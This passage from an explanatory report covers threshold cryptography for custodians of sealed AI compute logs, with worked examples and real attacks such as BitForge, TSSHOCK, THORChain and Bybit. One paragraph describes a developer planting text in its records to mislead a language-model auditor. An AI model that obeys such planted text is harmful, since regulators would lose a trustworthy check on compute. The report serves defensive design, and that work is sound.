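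A custodian who saw the other contributions before choosing its own could influence the result. *Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents this for Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains. Each participant publishes its contribution in encrypted form and splits the decryption key among all the participants. Once they have a list of enough valid contributions, the participants open them all. By then, nobody can adjust a contribution to suit the others, and nobody can withdraw one because the rest of the group can open it without its author's help. The list needs only one more contribution than the number of participants who might be corrupt, which ensures that at least one contribution is honestly random.

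Joint generation prevents a dealer from reading the logs alone. It does not stop three custodians from pooling their shares afterwards.

### Shares that custodians can check

A dishonest dealer could give out numbers that don't lie on one curve, and the custodians would find out only when they tried to open a log. A custodian could do similar damage later by submitting a false share. If the university submitted 9 instead of 10, the first three custodians would get 3·8 − 3·7 + 9 = 12, a wrong key, and would not know who was responsible.

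*Verifiable secret sharing* lets the recipients detect both tricks. Breidenbach and colleagues build on a method by Paul Feldman, in which the dealer publishes a version of the curve disguised using powers of a fixed number. In this small example, the number is 8 and the arithmetic is modulo 103. These values fit the curve because 8¹⁷ is 1 modulo 103, so the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps.

The curve's numbers are 13, 10 and 2, so the dealer publishes 8¹³ = 30, 8¹⁰ = 93 and 8² = 64, all modulo 103. The cloud provider, whose x is 1, multiplies the three published values and gets 61. It also raises 8 to the power of its share, which is 8, and gets 61 again, so the share is valid. If the dealer had sent 9, the provider would have got 76 and known that something was wrong. The other custodians do the same check after raising 93 to the power x and 64 to the power x². In real use, the numbers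 are so large that no known method on today's computers can work back from the published values to the curve.

This check stops a dealer from secretly making the logs impossible to open, and it identifies a custodian who submits a false share. A custodian can still refuse to submit a share, and three custodians with valid shares can still read the logs without permission. The check covers only the key, so the developer could encrypt a meaningless file with a valid key. To test for this, the custodians should occasionally open a randomly chosen old log.

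### Opening one record at a time

In Shamir's cheque-signing example, a machine reads three executives' cards, assembles the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so it stores no secrets between uses. But anyone who tampers with the machine can copy the key the next time the machine assembles it. If the key were the one for the compute log, that person could then open every day's records.

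*Threshold decryption* avoids this risk. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties jointly run a cryptographic algorithm without combining the secret key in one place. The custodians use their key shares separately and combine only the results.

Suppose the developer encrypts each day's log with a new *day key*, then uses another number, the *mask*, to hide the day key. The custodians' public key is 30, from the previous example. For one day in March, the developer picks a random number, say 5. Working modulo 103, it calculates 30⁵ = 34, which it uses as the mask, and 8⁵ = 14, which it stores beside the encrypted log. It then deletes the 5.

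To find the mask, each of three custodians raises 14 to the power of its share. The audit firm gets 14⁷ = 8, the university gets 14¹⁰ = 13 and the regulator gets 14⁰ = 1. Anyone can combine these answers by using the group's multipliers as powers. The multipliers were 6, −8 and 3, and −8 is the same as 9 modulo 17:

8⁶ × 13⁹ × 1³ = 34 modulo 103.

The result uncovers only one day key. The next day's log has a different random number and therefore a different mask, so a reader authorised to see one log cannot use the result to open the rest. With realistic numbers, the custodians' answers do not reveal their shares either. But three disloyal custodians can answer for as many logs as they like, or skip the procedure and pool their shares.

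No NIST standard covers these methods yet. By October 2026, teams had sent NIST 60 preview write-ups, including designs for threshold decryption, joint key generation and verifiable sharing. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions only after that month's talks. Brandão and Peralta want submitters to prove that their threshold schemes are secure against participants who break the protocol's rules. They accept a less formal argument for security against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, because proofs are difficult. They also ask submitters to describe what fails if more participants are corrupt than the scheme allows, and buyers of such a system should ask this too. Even a sound design can have flaws that let an attacker succeed with fewer custodians than the threshold.

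Quantum computers are another danger to records that must stay secret for decades. A large one could compute the key from the published powers, so anyone who had kept a copy of the encrypted logs could open them without any custodian's help. Several of the designs submitted to NIST use mathematics intended to resist this attack.

### Replacing shares before a thief has enough

An attacker can compromise custodians one at a time. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues point out in *Proactive secret sharing* that ordinary threshold sharing is therefore safe only if the attacker compromises fewer than the threshold number of holders over the secret's entire lifetime.

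Shamir had already suggested remedying this by replacing the curve with a new one that gives the same key. In a joint version of this *share refresh*, every custodian contributes a random curve whose height at x = 0 is zero, and each custodian adds the resulting values to its share. Suppose the contributions add up to 4x + x². The shares 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11 then become 13, 2, 14, 15 and 5. The first three custodians still recover the key, since 3·13 − 3·2 + 14 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. A thief who stole the cloud provider's and the audit firm's old shares and the university's new one would get 3·8 − 3·7 + 14 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17, not the key.

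In the earlier calculation, with a 0.05 risk per custodian per year, a thief had about a 0.32 chance of collecting three shares over ten years if the shares never changed. If the shares are refreshed every year, the thief needs three from the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 0.012. This assumes that each leak is a single event. A custodian who stays disloyal will leak its new share as well.

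Refreshing also relies on custodians destroying their old shares, and nobody can confirm that they have. Any three who keep shares from the same year can still combine them later. If someone has already assembled the key, new shares make no difference, because the key is the same.

An attacker may also try to disrupt the refresh by delaying messages between custodians. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a version that does not depend on messages arriving on time. The protocol by Breidenbach and colleagues can also move the key to a different group with a different threshold, such as from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7. Each old custodian splits its share among the new group, and the new custodians combine the pieces they receive. But three old custodians who kept the shares they were supposed to destroy could still open the logs, so dismissing an untrustworthy custodian does not remove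 the risk immediately.

### No trace of an unauthorised opening

In the classical scheme, any three of the five custodians can open every log without leaving a record. They can read their shares to each other over the phone and decrypt a copy of the logs on a laptop. The other two custodians would not notice, and a log of official requests would not include the decryption unless somebody filed a request for it.

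Joint generation, share checks, threshold decryption and refreshing do not remove this limit, because the calculation is the same with or without permission. A custodian could keep its share in a device that answers requests without releasing the share. Three such custodians could still answer an unauthorised request, but each device might keep a record that an inspector could find. Some newer schemes aim to expose colluders or make collusion expensive.

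### Getting an answer without opening the log

A regulator may only need to know whether a training run took place. There are three ways to check this kind of fact without letting anyone read the log, but each requires trust in something else.

With *computation on shares*, also called secure multi-party computation, the owners split the data instead of a key. Suppose the developer and the cloud provider want to find the gap between their chip-hour totals for March without disclosing either total. Each splits its total into three shares, one for each of three computing parties. Each party subtracts its share of the developer's total from its share of the provider's. When the parties combine their results, they get the gap (7.2 million chip-hours in the earlier example) but learn neither total. Multiplying or comparing secret numbers is slower because the parties must exchange messages at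 each step.

The developer and the provider now rely on the computing parties not to collude, because enough of them together can reconstruct both totals. Some protocols also assume that every party follows the instructions, so one dishonest party could spoil the result. Larger calculations can take a lot of time and communication. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites a two-party system that took 30 seconds and gigabytes of messages to run ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, once.

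A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces an outsider that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer could use one to prove that the log behind a published hash has no job above 10²⁵ operations. It would turn the check into a long series of additions and multiplications, run them on the log and produce a short proof that the results are correct. Nobody outside the company needs a key, so there are no custodians who could leak the log. But only the developer can make the proof, and it can refuse to do so.

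Scaramuzza and colleagues say that such proofs shift trust without removing it. The outsider no longer has to trust the developer's calculation, but does have to trust the proof system and the link between the proof and the real records. A developer can prove facts about one model while its customers use another, and it can prove that a false log contains no large run. The developer and the cloud provider can therefore still forge or omit records. Some proof systems begin with a setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can prove false statements. If several parties run the setup, each with its own secret number, all of them would have to collude to prove a false statement this way.

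In tests by Scaramuzza and colleagues, a 110-parameter model that predicts people's income took about 0.6 seconds to prove, over 100,000 times as long as running it. Checking the proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The largest model they tested had 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Adding up the jobs in a compute log is much simpler than running a large AI model, so it is a more realistic use of these proofs.

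The third method uses a *sealed processor*, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can sign a statement identifying the exact program it is running. The developer and the auditor both sign a plan that specifies the program and what it may disclose. The developer then sends in its encrypted records, and the program releases only what the plan allows. Some designers call this an "auditor in a box".

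This approach requires trusting the chip maker. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, a fault in the chip's built-in code, or an attack that reads secrets from side effects such as timing, can break both secrecy and correctness. In return, the systems they cite took only 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as an unprotected calculation.

The two signers could also agree on a program that always gives a harmless answer, so a third party should be able to inspect the plan. Even a yes-or-no program that works as intended leaks some information each time it runs, and an auditor who may ask a thousand questions can learn a lot, so the plan needs to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

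The program could use a language model to answer questions that need judgement, such as whether a job's description matches its code. The developer might then plant text in its records to mislead the model. If the model is publicly available, the developer can practise on its own copy until the trick works. Choosing one of several models at random when the program starts would make this harder, because the planted text would have to fool all of them. A program that only adds up operations doesn't have this weakness.

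### One authorised request

Suppose the five custodians generated their key jointly and have since removed the links between themselves. The developer and the regulator each keep a copy of the encrypted logs. The developer has also published a hash of the encrypted file every day. Then the newspaper publishes its allegation about the March run.

1. The regulator writes a request that identifies the 31 encrypted logs for March by their published hashes. Without the hashes, someone could slip April's logs into a request for March. The request also states the question, the program that will answer it and who will receive the answer. The regulator signs it and enters it in the transparency log, where all the custodians can see it.

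2. Each custodian compares the request with the rules. The audit firm, the university and the regulator approve it. The non-profit thinks that the newspaper's evidence is too thin, and the cloud provider does not reply. Three approvals are enough.

3. The three approving custodians calculate one answer for each of the 31 logs, 93 in all, and attach proof that they used their real shares. They encrypt the answers for a sealed processor so that no person can combine them.

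4. The processor recovers the 31 day keys, decrypts the logs and checks each one against the hash published in March. If one does not match, it reports the date, and the developer has to explain.

5. The processor adds up the operations and chip-hours. It reports whether any job exceeded 10²⁵ operations and gives the total number of chip-hours, which the regulator compares with the cloud provider's bill. If the answer is yes or the totals disagree, the regulator can file a second request for a named team to read particular logs.

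6. The custodians enter their approvals and the signed answer in the transparency log.

The processor's signature makes it harder to certify the logs falsely. When only the audit firm read the logs, it could misreport them without anyone's help. Now anyone can check the firm's report against the signed answer, which could be false only if the chip had a flaw, the program was misleading, or the developer and the cloud provider supplied false records.

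## Attacks that need fewer custodians than the threshold

An attacker may not need to corrupt three custodians to get the three valid shares or approvals that a 3-of-5 threshold requires, even if the custodians have none of the links that weakened Ronin and Multichain. Faulty software can leak honest custodians' shares to a dishonest one, and a false display can trick honest custodians into approving something they didn't intend to. The known cases come from cryptocurrency, where people soon notice a stolen key because money is missing. If someone used the same kind of attack to read a compute log, there might be no sign of it.

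### Proofs that were missing or easy to fake

In 2023, two security firms disclosed flaws in software for *threshold signatures*. Custodians produce a single signature of this kind from their key shares, without assembling the key. Custodians of AI evidence could use one to approve a request or sign a log's tree head. Threshold signatures are hard to produce with ECDSA, the signature method of Bitcoin and Ethereum, because each pair of signers has to multiply their secret numbers without revealing them to each other.

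In GG18 and GG20, two widely used designs for this, the first signer encrypts its number and sends it to the second. The second can multiply the encrypted number by its own secret and add a random mask without decrypting it. When the first signer decrypts the result, the mask hides the second signer's secret. This is safe only if the first signer's encryption key is the product of two large primes. If the key secretly has small factors, the replies can reveal the remainder when the second signer's secret is divided by each factor, and enough remainders identify the secret. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7.

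Each signer should therefore have to prove in zero knowledge that its key is well formed. Fireblocks, which sells a rival system, reported in *BitForge* that GG18 and GG20 lacked a necessary proof, so even software that followed the published designs was vulnerable. An attacker could extract the full key after 16 signatures in some products but might need a billion in others. Fireblocks also reported that products based on a third design, Lindell17, departed from the published paper in handling failed signatures, which let an attacker get the key after about 200 signature requests. It counted more than 15 affected wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects, and praised Coinbase's wallet service and Zengo for prompt repairs.

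Verichains, a blockchain security firm, found software that required a proof but accepted fake ones. In its TSSHOCK demonstrations, one dishonest signer obtained the whole key after one or two signatures, and the other signers saw nothing unusual.

One mistake was to join values with a dollar sign before hashing them. The pair "a$" and "b" then produces the same text as "a" and "$b", so a cheat can rearrange the values without changing the hash. Another mistake, by Multichain's programmers, was to run a test once instead of 128 times. A cheat has a 1/2 chance of passing each round by guessing, so one round offers almost no protection, while guessing all 128 is practically impossible. Other programmers replaced the repeated rounds with a single larger test that is unsound for the kind of numbers involved.

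| Software | Mistake | Status that Verichains reported |
|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain's tss-lib | Ambiguous joining | Fixed |
| THORChain's version of tss-lib | Ambiguous joining | Fixed |
| Swingby's version of tss-lib | Ambiguous joining | Not fixed |
| Taurus's multi-party-sig | Ambiguous joining | Fixed |
| Axelar's tofn | Single larger test | Not fixed; Axelar said its network did not use threshold ECDSA |
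| ING Bank's threshold-signatures | Single larger test | Not fixed; Verichains could not reach the owner |
| ZenGo X's multi-party-ecdsa | Single larger test | No fix planned; Zengo said it did not use the code in production |

The repairs added the missing proofs, restored the full number of rounds and encoded the values unambiguously. Verichains also told users to generate new keys, because a thief who had already extracted a key could still use it after the repair. Replacing a stolen decryption key does not protect any records the thief has already copied.

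These attacks do not work against the threshold decryption described for the compute log, because no custodian in that scheme multiplies its secret by another's. Custodians can also avoid joint signatures where separate signatures are enough. If a log requires signatures from four of five witnesses, each with its own key, there is no shared key for a witness to extract.

### The THORChain theft of 2026

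On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from one of the five vaults of THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. In its first report, THORChain said that the thief had joined as a validator two days earlier and exploited a flaw in GG20, but that it was still investigating the root cause. Its later reports give a detailed explanation.

A THORChain vault with 18 validators needs 12 of them to sign, but a thief stole from one while controlling a single validator. According to THORChain, the thief's validator used a malformed encryption key and deliberately made signing fail 864 times over two and a half days. Each failure looked like an ordinary fault and leaked a little of the other validators' key shares. Eventually the thief could sign alone, with a signature identical to a proper one, and automatic safeguards had nothing to detect until the money moved.

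The attack combined three software faults. The software did not check that each encryption key had exactly two prime factors, and it accepted a range proof that was not actually tied to the number the validator submitted. It also chose one random value from too small a range, which exposed the mask protecting the other validators' secrets. THORChain's security team says that fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

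The malformed key belongs to the class of weakness that BitForge and TSSHOCK had disclosed. THORChain estimates that this weakness alone would have given an attacker about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning anything useful in each signing session. In late 2025, its team checked the software against both disclosures and concluded that neither attack applied. By then, the maintainers of tss-lib had fixed all three faults, two in 2023 and one in 2024, but THORChain still used an older copy.

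THORChain calls the attack previously unknown, which is fair for the combination but less so for its parts. The general cause is well supported, since THORChain's team reproduced the attack with help from two cryptographers, and zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* also attributes the theft to a flawed implementation of GG20. Multichain is a weaker case because, although its software also had a TSSHOCK flaw, the company traced its 2023 losses to its chief executive's cloud account.

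Counting failures per validator would have given THORChain a warning, and it now plans to do so. Custodians who sign only one tree head a day should certainly notice hundreds of failures. But if their software has a flaw that leaks the key after 16 successful signatures, a malicious custodian could obtain it in just over two weeks without causing any failures.

### Spoiling the key during its creation

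In the older Pedersen method of joint key generation, the last participant can see what the public key would be with and without its contribution, and can drop out if it prefers the key without it. Suppose it wants the public key to be an even number. Each of the two possible keys is even about half the time, so being able to choose between them raises its chance of getting an even key from about 1/2 to about 3/4.

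This participant has biased the key but still does not know its value. Whether the bias matters depends on what the group uses the key for. Breidenbach and colleagues note that the bias is harmless for threshold versions of Schnorr signatures, a simpler method, but makes threshold ECDSA insecure. Their protocol prevents this bias, so its users need not analyse each application separately.

A custodian can also make the key harder to recover. With a 3-of-5 threshold, no custodian's curve should have a term above x². If one custodian adds a term in x⁵, the combined curve has that term too. Determining the curve then takes six shares, and the custodians have only five. Everyone's shares can still pass the usual check, because the dishonest custodian publishes values that match its curve with the extra term.

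Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) reported ten implementations that allowed this *threshold raising*. The remedy is to count the values each participant publishes and stop if anyone has published too many or too few. For a 3-of-5 key, each custodian should publish exactly three. Trail of Bits noticed the problem while reviewing software from Chainflip, which already made this check. Of the maintainers it contacted, four said they had fixed the flaw or planned to. Trust Machines was slow to reply, but its software later gained the check, according to mpcsec, a shared catalogue of such mistakes.

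In the coalition table for the compute log, three custodians had to refuse their shares to withhold the logs, but a single custodian can withhold them by raising the threshold. That custodian might be able to keep access for itself, because it knows its own extra terms and can subtract their effect. It would need two other custodians' help to open a log, but the other four could not open one without it.

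If this happens when the custodians first create the key, they can discover it before they use the key to protect any records. The danger is greater when they refresh the shares or move the key to a new group, because the key already protects records and the old shares may be gone. Trail of Bits found no vulnerable software for that operation, but warned that most of the usual designs would be vulnerable if programmers left out the check.

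### Bybit: three loyal signers and a false display

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its ether in a wallet that required three signatures. On 21 February 2025, during what looked like a routine transfer, its signers approved an instruction that gave thieves control of the wallet. The thieves took more than 400,000 ether, and the total loss was about $1.5 billion. The signatures were genuine, and nobody has suggested that the signers were disloyal.

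The signers used a web interface supplied by another company, Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves altered the interface's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the altered code sent a different instruction to the signer's device. It then put the original details back beside the new signature, so the next signer would see nothing wrong on the web page.

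Bybit's signing devices were separate from the web page, but this did not protect it. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a device could have shown and found that the true and false instructions were similar strings of technical data. The most important difference was the type of operation, but Bybit had legitimately approved the same type in January. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said he had not checked the data on his device.

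Five days after the Bybit theft, The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported that investigators at Sygnia had traced the altered code to a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer. Safe{Wallet}, working with the security firm Mandiant, reached the same conclusion. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) says that the intruders compromised the developer's laptop and took over active logins to Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had said that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices, but this explanation was wrong. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

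The same trick would work on the compute log. Suppose the custodians receive requests through one web portal. An intruder could make the portal display the regulator's request for March while sending the custodians' devices a request to decrypt the whole year's logs for a different recipient. Three loyal custodians would approve, and the intruder could read all of the logs. Publishing each request in the transparency log helps only if the custodians read that log without using the same portal.

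### Tests before entrusting evidence to a scheme

The supplier should provide a security proof that matches the version the custodians will run. The proof has to cover how they create the key, since many proofs assume that a trusted dealer creates it. *Non-Interactive Threshold Signatures*, for example, first analyses the FROST2 signature scheme with trusted key generation, then proves it secure when the signers generate the key jointly, which is what users want in practice. The supplier should also list every departure from the published design, including how the program handles failures, and every later security fix it has not adopted. The list of departures should have exposed the Lindell17 flaw, and the list of missing fixes would have exposed all three of THORChain's flaws.

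An independent code review can find mistakes that a proof does not cover. Trail of Bits' *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard* (2024), a five-week review of one company's threshold software, found 15 issues, including the missing check for threshold raising and a failure to enforce zero-knowledge proofs. But a problem can remain after a review reports it. Kudelski Security reported the dollar-sign problem in tss-lib in 2019 but rated it low severity, and the first repair did not remove the underlying fault. Custodians should read the whole report, including the minor findings, and ask the reviewer whether a dishonest custodian could combine them. They should also request another review after any change to the cryptographic code.

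After generating the key, the custodians should check the real threshold before they encrypt any evidence. They can count the published values to see whether anyone has raised it. They can also check that the combined value for the highest power, which was 64 in the earlier small example, is not 1. If it is 1, the curve is really a straight line and two shares are enough. Groups of three should then try to open a dummy record. Each custodian should sit out at least one trial, because a custodian who has raised the threshold might be able to hide it by taking part. Three trials are enough for each of the five custodians to both take part and sit out at least once. The custodians should repeat the checks whenever they refresh or move the shares, but the checks will not reveal that someone has already extracted the key.

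Using more than one implementation limits the damage from a single mistake. The implementations need different origins, because projects often share code. THORChain, Multichain, Swingby and Threshold Network, for example, all used modified copies of tss-lib. Even separately written implementations of the same design would share its flaws, as GG18 and GG20 showed. THORChain is considering vaults that need two signatures from two different cryptographic methods. For the compute log, the developer could split each day key into two random parts and protect each part with a different scheme. An attacker would have to break both schemes, but a failure in either would make the log unreadable. If each independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing the log would be about 2%.

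Each custodian needs a separate display of what it is approving. The device that holds the share should show the dates, question, program and recipient in plain words, deriving them from the exact data it is about to process. The device should not depend on the portal or its supplier. Rivas and colleagues also suggest checking transactions automatically against fixed policies. A custodian's device could refuse any request for more than 31 logs or for an unlisted recipient. A reviewer can test these protections by altering a dummy request while the portal still displays the original, without warning the custodians, and counting how many approve it.

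## Providing for lost keys and absent custodians

Precautions against hackers and false displays do not help if a custodian loses its share, goes bankrupt or stops replying. In 2025 and 2026, two sets of electronic votes could not be counted because the people responsible for opening them could not produce their keys.

### An election without a result

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of encryption researchers, held its 2025 election on Helios, an online system that encrypts every vote. Three trustees from the election committee each held part of the decryption key, and the count required all three parts. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the notice in which the association reported that one trustee had "irretrievably lost" their part through an honest mistake. Because the system was designed so that no two trustees could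 work out the result or read individual votes, the two who still had their parts could not finish the count.

According to heise online's *WTF*, the voting had taken a month and was meant to fill seven positions. The association immediately started a new election and introduced a fixed procedure for looking after the keys, and the trustee resigned. Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that any two of the three keys would be enough in the new election.

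Under the new rule, two trustees can read the votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Four trustees with a threshold of three would have protected the election against two conspirators and against one lost key.

The IACR's members could vote again, but an AI developer cannot go back and record March's computing a second time. If three of the five custodians of the hypothetical compute log lose their shares, only the developer's own unencrypted copy remains. Outsiders could check that copy against the published hash only if the developer had also kept the random number. A developer that had hidden a large training run would have good reason to say it had lost its copy too.

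### Three USB sticks in Basel

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt let citizens living abroad and some voters with disabilities vote online through a Swiss Post system. On 5 March 2026, three days before a national vote, the canton warned the federal government that it might not be able to decrypt the votes. It told the public the next day, when about 1,800 votes had arrived. Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reported that the canton blamed the USB sticks used to decrypt the ballot box and had no indications of manipulation by third parties. According to PCtipp's *E-Voting-Panne im Kanton Basel-Stadt* (2026), voting continued until noon on 7 March, bringing the total to 2,048 votes, and IT specialists tried several times to fix the problem but failed.

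Official accounts differed on whether one stick or several had failed. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), Luca Urgese, a member of the cantonal parliament, asked the government which was correct, whether there was a backup, and why votes had kept coming in after the announcement. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a security researcher who has studied the Swiss Post system, quotes a government spokesman as saying that officials had tried three sticks with the correct code and none had worked.

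Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (2025) had set out the canton's normal procedure three months earlier. Officials generated the decryption key from two passwords, one belonging to an administrative board and the other to an electoral board, so each password worked like a share in a 2-of-2 arrangement. The canton stored the passwords on separate sticks, with backups, and gave the sticks to different people. If officials followed this procedure in March and all three failed sticks held these passwords, at least two held the same password, so a backup failed along with its original.

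The canton used PIN-protected sticks with built-in encryption and listed only one current model. It kept all of its voting hardware in the town hall, although in different safes and locked rooms. Dividing the sticks among several people made it harder for one person to open the ballot box, but did not protect against a fault in that model or a mistake in preparing the sticks.

### Accident or sabotage

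If each stick had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of three given sticks all failing would be one in a million. Reversemode does not believe that three secure sticks can fail at the same time. It suggests that someone with physical access entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves, as such devices commonly do.

The arithmetic is a good argument against coincidence, but a single accident could still have affected all the sticks. The canton could have bought a faulty batch or set them all up wrongly. Even if the sticks did erase themselves, an honest official might have tried an outdated PIN on each one. SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* reports a suggestion by the security specialist Stefan Rothenbühler that someone had forgotten an expiry date on the electronic keys. Nobody has publicly established that any of this happened.

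According to SRF, prosecutors found indications that justified an initial suspicion of a crime and opened a case on suspected electoral fraud. That suspicion is enough to begin an investigation but does not establish that anyone tampered with the sticks. Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026) reported that the canton had suspended online voting until the end of the year while investigators sought the cause through an external inquiry and the criminal case. The uncounted votes did not affect the results, which were clear-cut.

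Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that the trials were still suspended on 30 November 2026. It attributes the failure to a technical breakdown but gives no findings from either investigation. The cantonal government had upheld one voter's complaint that the failure violated her political rights. She also wanted the government to consider whether the chancellery had breached its duty of care, but Switzerland's Federal Court ruled her further appeal inadmissible without deciding why the sticks failed.

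Custodians can make a device failure easier to investigate by recording when each device last worked and who has handled it since. Basel-Stadt's procedure required two people to record every removal from a safe and every return. A dated test of each stick would have narrowed the period that investigators had to examine.

### Recovery as another way in

A backup protects against loss because someone can use it without the original, and is dangerous for the same reason. The following table shows how different recovery methods would affect the 3-of-5 compute log.

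| Recovery method | What the log could survive | Who could then read it |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | Two lost shares | Any three custodians |
| Each custodian keeps a spare at a second site of its own | A fire or a broken device at every custodian | Any three custodians, but more of their staff could leak a share |
| Each custodian gives a copy to the next one in a circle | Three absent custodians | Any two custodians |
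| One firm stores a copy of every share | The loss of all five originals | That firm alone |
| The regulator holds an emergency key | The loss of all five shares | The regulator alone |
| Three custodians rebuild a lost share | Two lost shares at a time, repeatedly | Any three custodians, or an impostor who gets them to rebuild three different shares |

Benaloh and colleagues described the circle remedy for three election trustees. With five custodians, any two would together hold at least three different shares. Anyone who can reset a custodian's password and then use its share effectively has a copy of that share.

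Rebuilding a lost share requires no stored copies. Suppose the audit firm loses its share, which was 7 in the small example with arithmetic modulo 17. The university, the regulator and the non-profit hold 10, 0 and 11, at x = 3, 4 and 5. Together they create a random curve whose height is zero at x = 2, the audit firm's position, such as −2 − 5x + 3x². At their own positions its heights are 10, 9 and 14. Each adds its height to its share and sends the audit firm the result, which gives 3, 9 and 8. The multipliers for finding a curve's height at x = 2 from these three points are 3, −3 and 1, so the firm calculates

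3·3 − 3·9 + 8 = −10,

which is 7 modulo 17. The added curve changes nothing at x = 2 and disguises the other shares, so the firm recovers its own share but learns neither theirs nor the key. The custodians should then refresh all the shares, in case somebody finds the lost one.

The helpers need to be sure the request comes from the audit firm. An impostor who obtains the rebuilt share has one of the three shares needed to open the log, and the real firm may not notice because its own share still works. At least two custodians should confirm the loss in person with a named officer of the firm.

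### The case against key recovery

Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, examined US government plans after Clipper for access to encrypted data. They argued that a system with key recovery is inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without it. Key recovery adds a second route to the data and a sensitive secret that someone has to guard for a long time.

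Several of their objections apply fully to sealed audit records. Insiders can abuse a recovery route. A store of recovery keys is an attractive target, because one break-in can expose many records. Recovery also conflicts with *forward secrecy*, the practice of destroying keys after use so that someone who later steals keys cannot read earlier messages. Custodians of a compute log must give up forward secrecy for as long as an auditor may need the records, but they can destroy their shares afterwards.

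Other objections depended on the government wanting fast, secret, round-the-clock access to the encrypted data of a very large number of users. Abelson and colleagues doubted that anyone could run such a system securely at that scale. Five custodians who receive a few requests a year can take several days over each one, check it by telephone and tell the developer about it. An arrangement that promised a regulator secret access within hours would lose these advantages.

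Abelson and colleagues also noted that the owner of stored files may need to recover a lost key, whereas two people whose encrypted call fails can simply start another. Audit records are stored files, so there is a reason to make their encryption keys recoverable. A signing key doesn't need a backup, because a log witness that loses its key can announce a new one and its old signatures remain valid. A backup would also give a forger something to steal.

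### A routine for keeping the key usable

The custodians can agree on the following routine before they accept any evidence. The periods are suggestions.

1. Before the developer seals its first log, the custodians carry out the dummy-record trials that check the threshold, using devices that have already spent some time in their normal storage. They test every backup as well as every original. The deputies should carry out one rehearsal without the usual keyholders.

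2. Every quarter, each custodian gives a dated zero-knowledge proof that it still has the share matching its published value. The custodians should not test their shares by processing a number that the tester supplies, because the tester could use the number stored beside a real log and obtain the means to open it. Once a year, they repeat the full rehearsal with a new dummy log.

3. A custodian that has not answered within ten working days counts as having failed the test. The same deadline applies to a request to open a log, although a custodian may refuse with written reasons. Silence leads to a visit, and does not lead automatically to replacement. Otherwise, an attacker could knock an honest custodian offline and have a friendly one installed in its place.

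4. If a custodian has lost its share but is otherwise reliable, the others rebuild it. If the custodian is leaving, the others choose and vet a successor, move the key to the new group by resharing and test the new shares before they destroy the old ones. They should not ask the departing custodian to hand over its share, because it could keep a copy that still worked.

5. The custodians enter every failed test, rebuilt share, replacement and use of a backup in the transparency log, with the reason and the names of those who approved it. The developer receives a notice at the same time. A custodian that loses its share three times in two years is then easy to spot.

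If each custodian independently has a 5% chance per year of losing their share, finding and repairing lost shares every year reduces the ten-year risk from about 32% to about 1.2%, the same reduction that yearly refreshing achieves for stolen shares. Quarterly repairs reduce it to about 0.08%. The custodians should also use different models of device to guard against a shared fault.

The developer should stop using a key as soon as there is serious doubt that it can still decrypt the logs. In Basel, about 250 more people cast electronic votes after the canton announced that it probably could not count them. A developer can switch to a new key the same day, so that at least the later logs remain readable.

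### When custodians may have colluded

Suppose the university and the non-profit report on the same morning that their devices have stopped working. The cloud provider, the audit firm and the regulator can still open the log, but one more loss would make it unreadable. They should move the key to a new group immediately, even if they don't yet know whether the failures were accidental or deliberate. If three devices had failed, the two remaining custodians could not move the key, and the evidence would depend on the developer's own copies.

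Nobody should keep entering codes into the failed devices, since some erase themselves after several wrong attempts. Anyone holding an untested backup should keep it away from the machine on which the originals failed, because that machine may have caused the failure. An investigator with no ties to the custodians should take the devices, the access records and the results of the last tests.

Moving the key preserves the custodians' ability to open the log but leaves the key itself unchanged, so three custodians who have already combined their shares can still use it. For all later logs, the developer therefore needs a new key held by people who are not under suspicion. It can also re-encrypt the old logs with the new key and have everyone delete the earlier encrypted copies, but this helps only if the colluders have not already taken their own copies.

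The developer should assume that the colluders have read every log they could have obtained, and decide whether to change any passwords, research plans or security measures that appear in them. If the developer used a different key each quarter, one assembled key would open only three months of logs, but three disloyal custodians who held shares of all the keys could still open everything.

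## Making collusion traceable or costly

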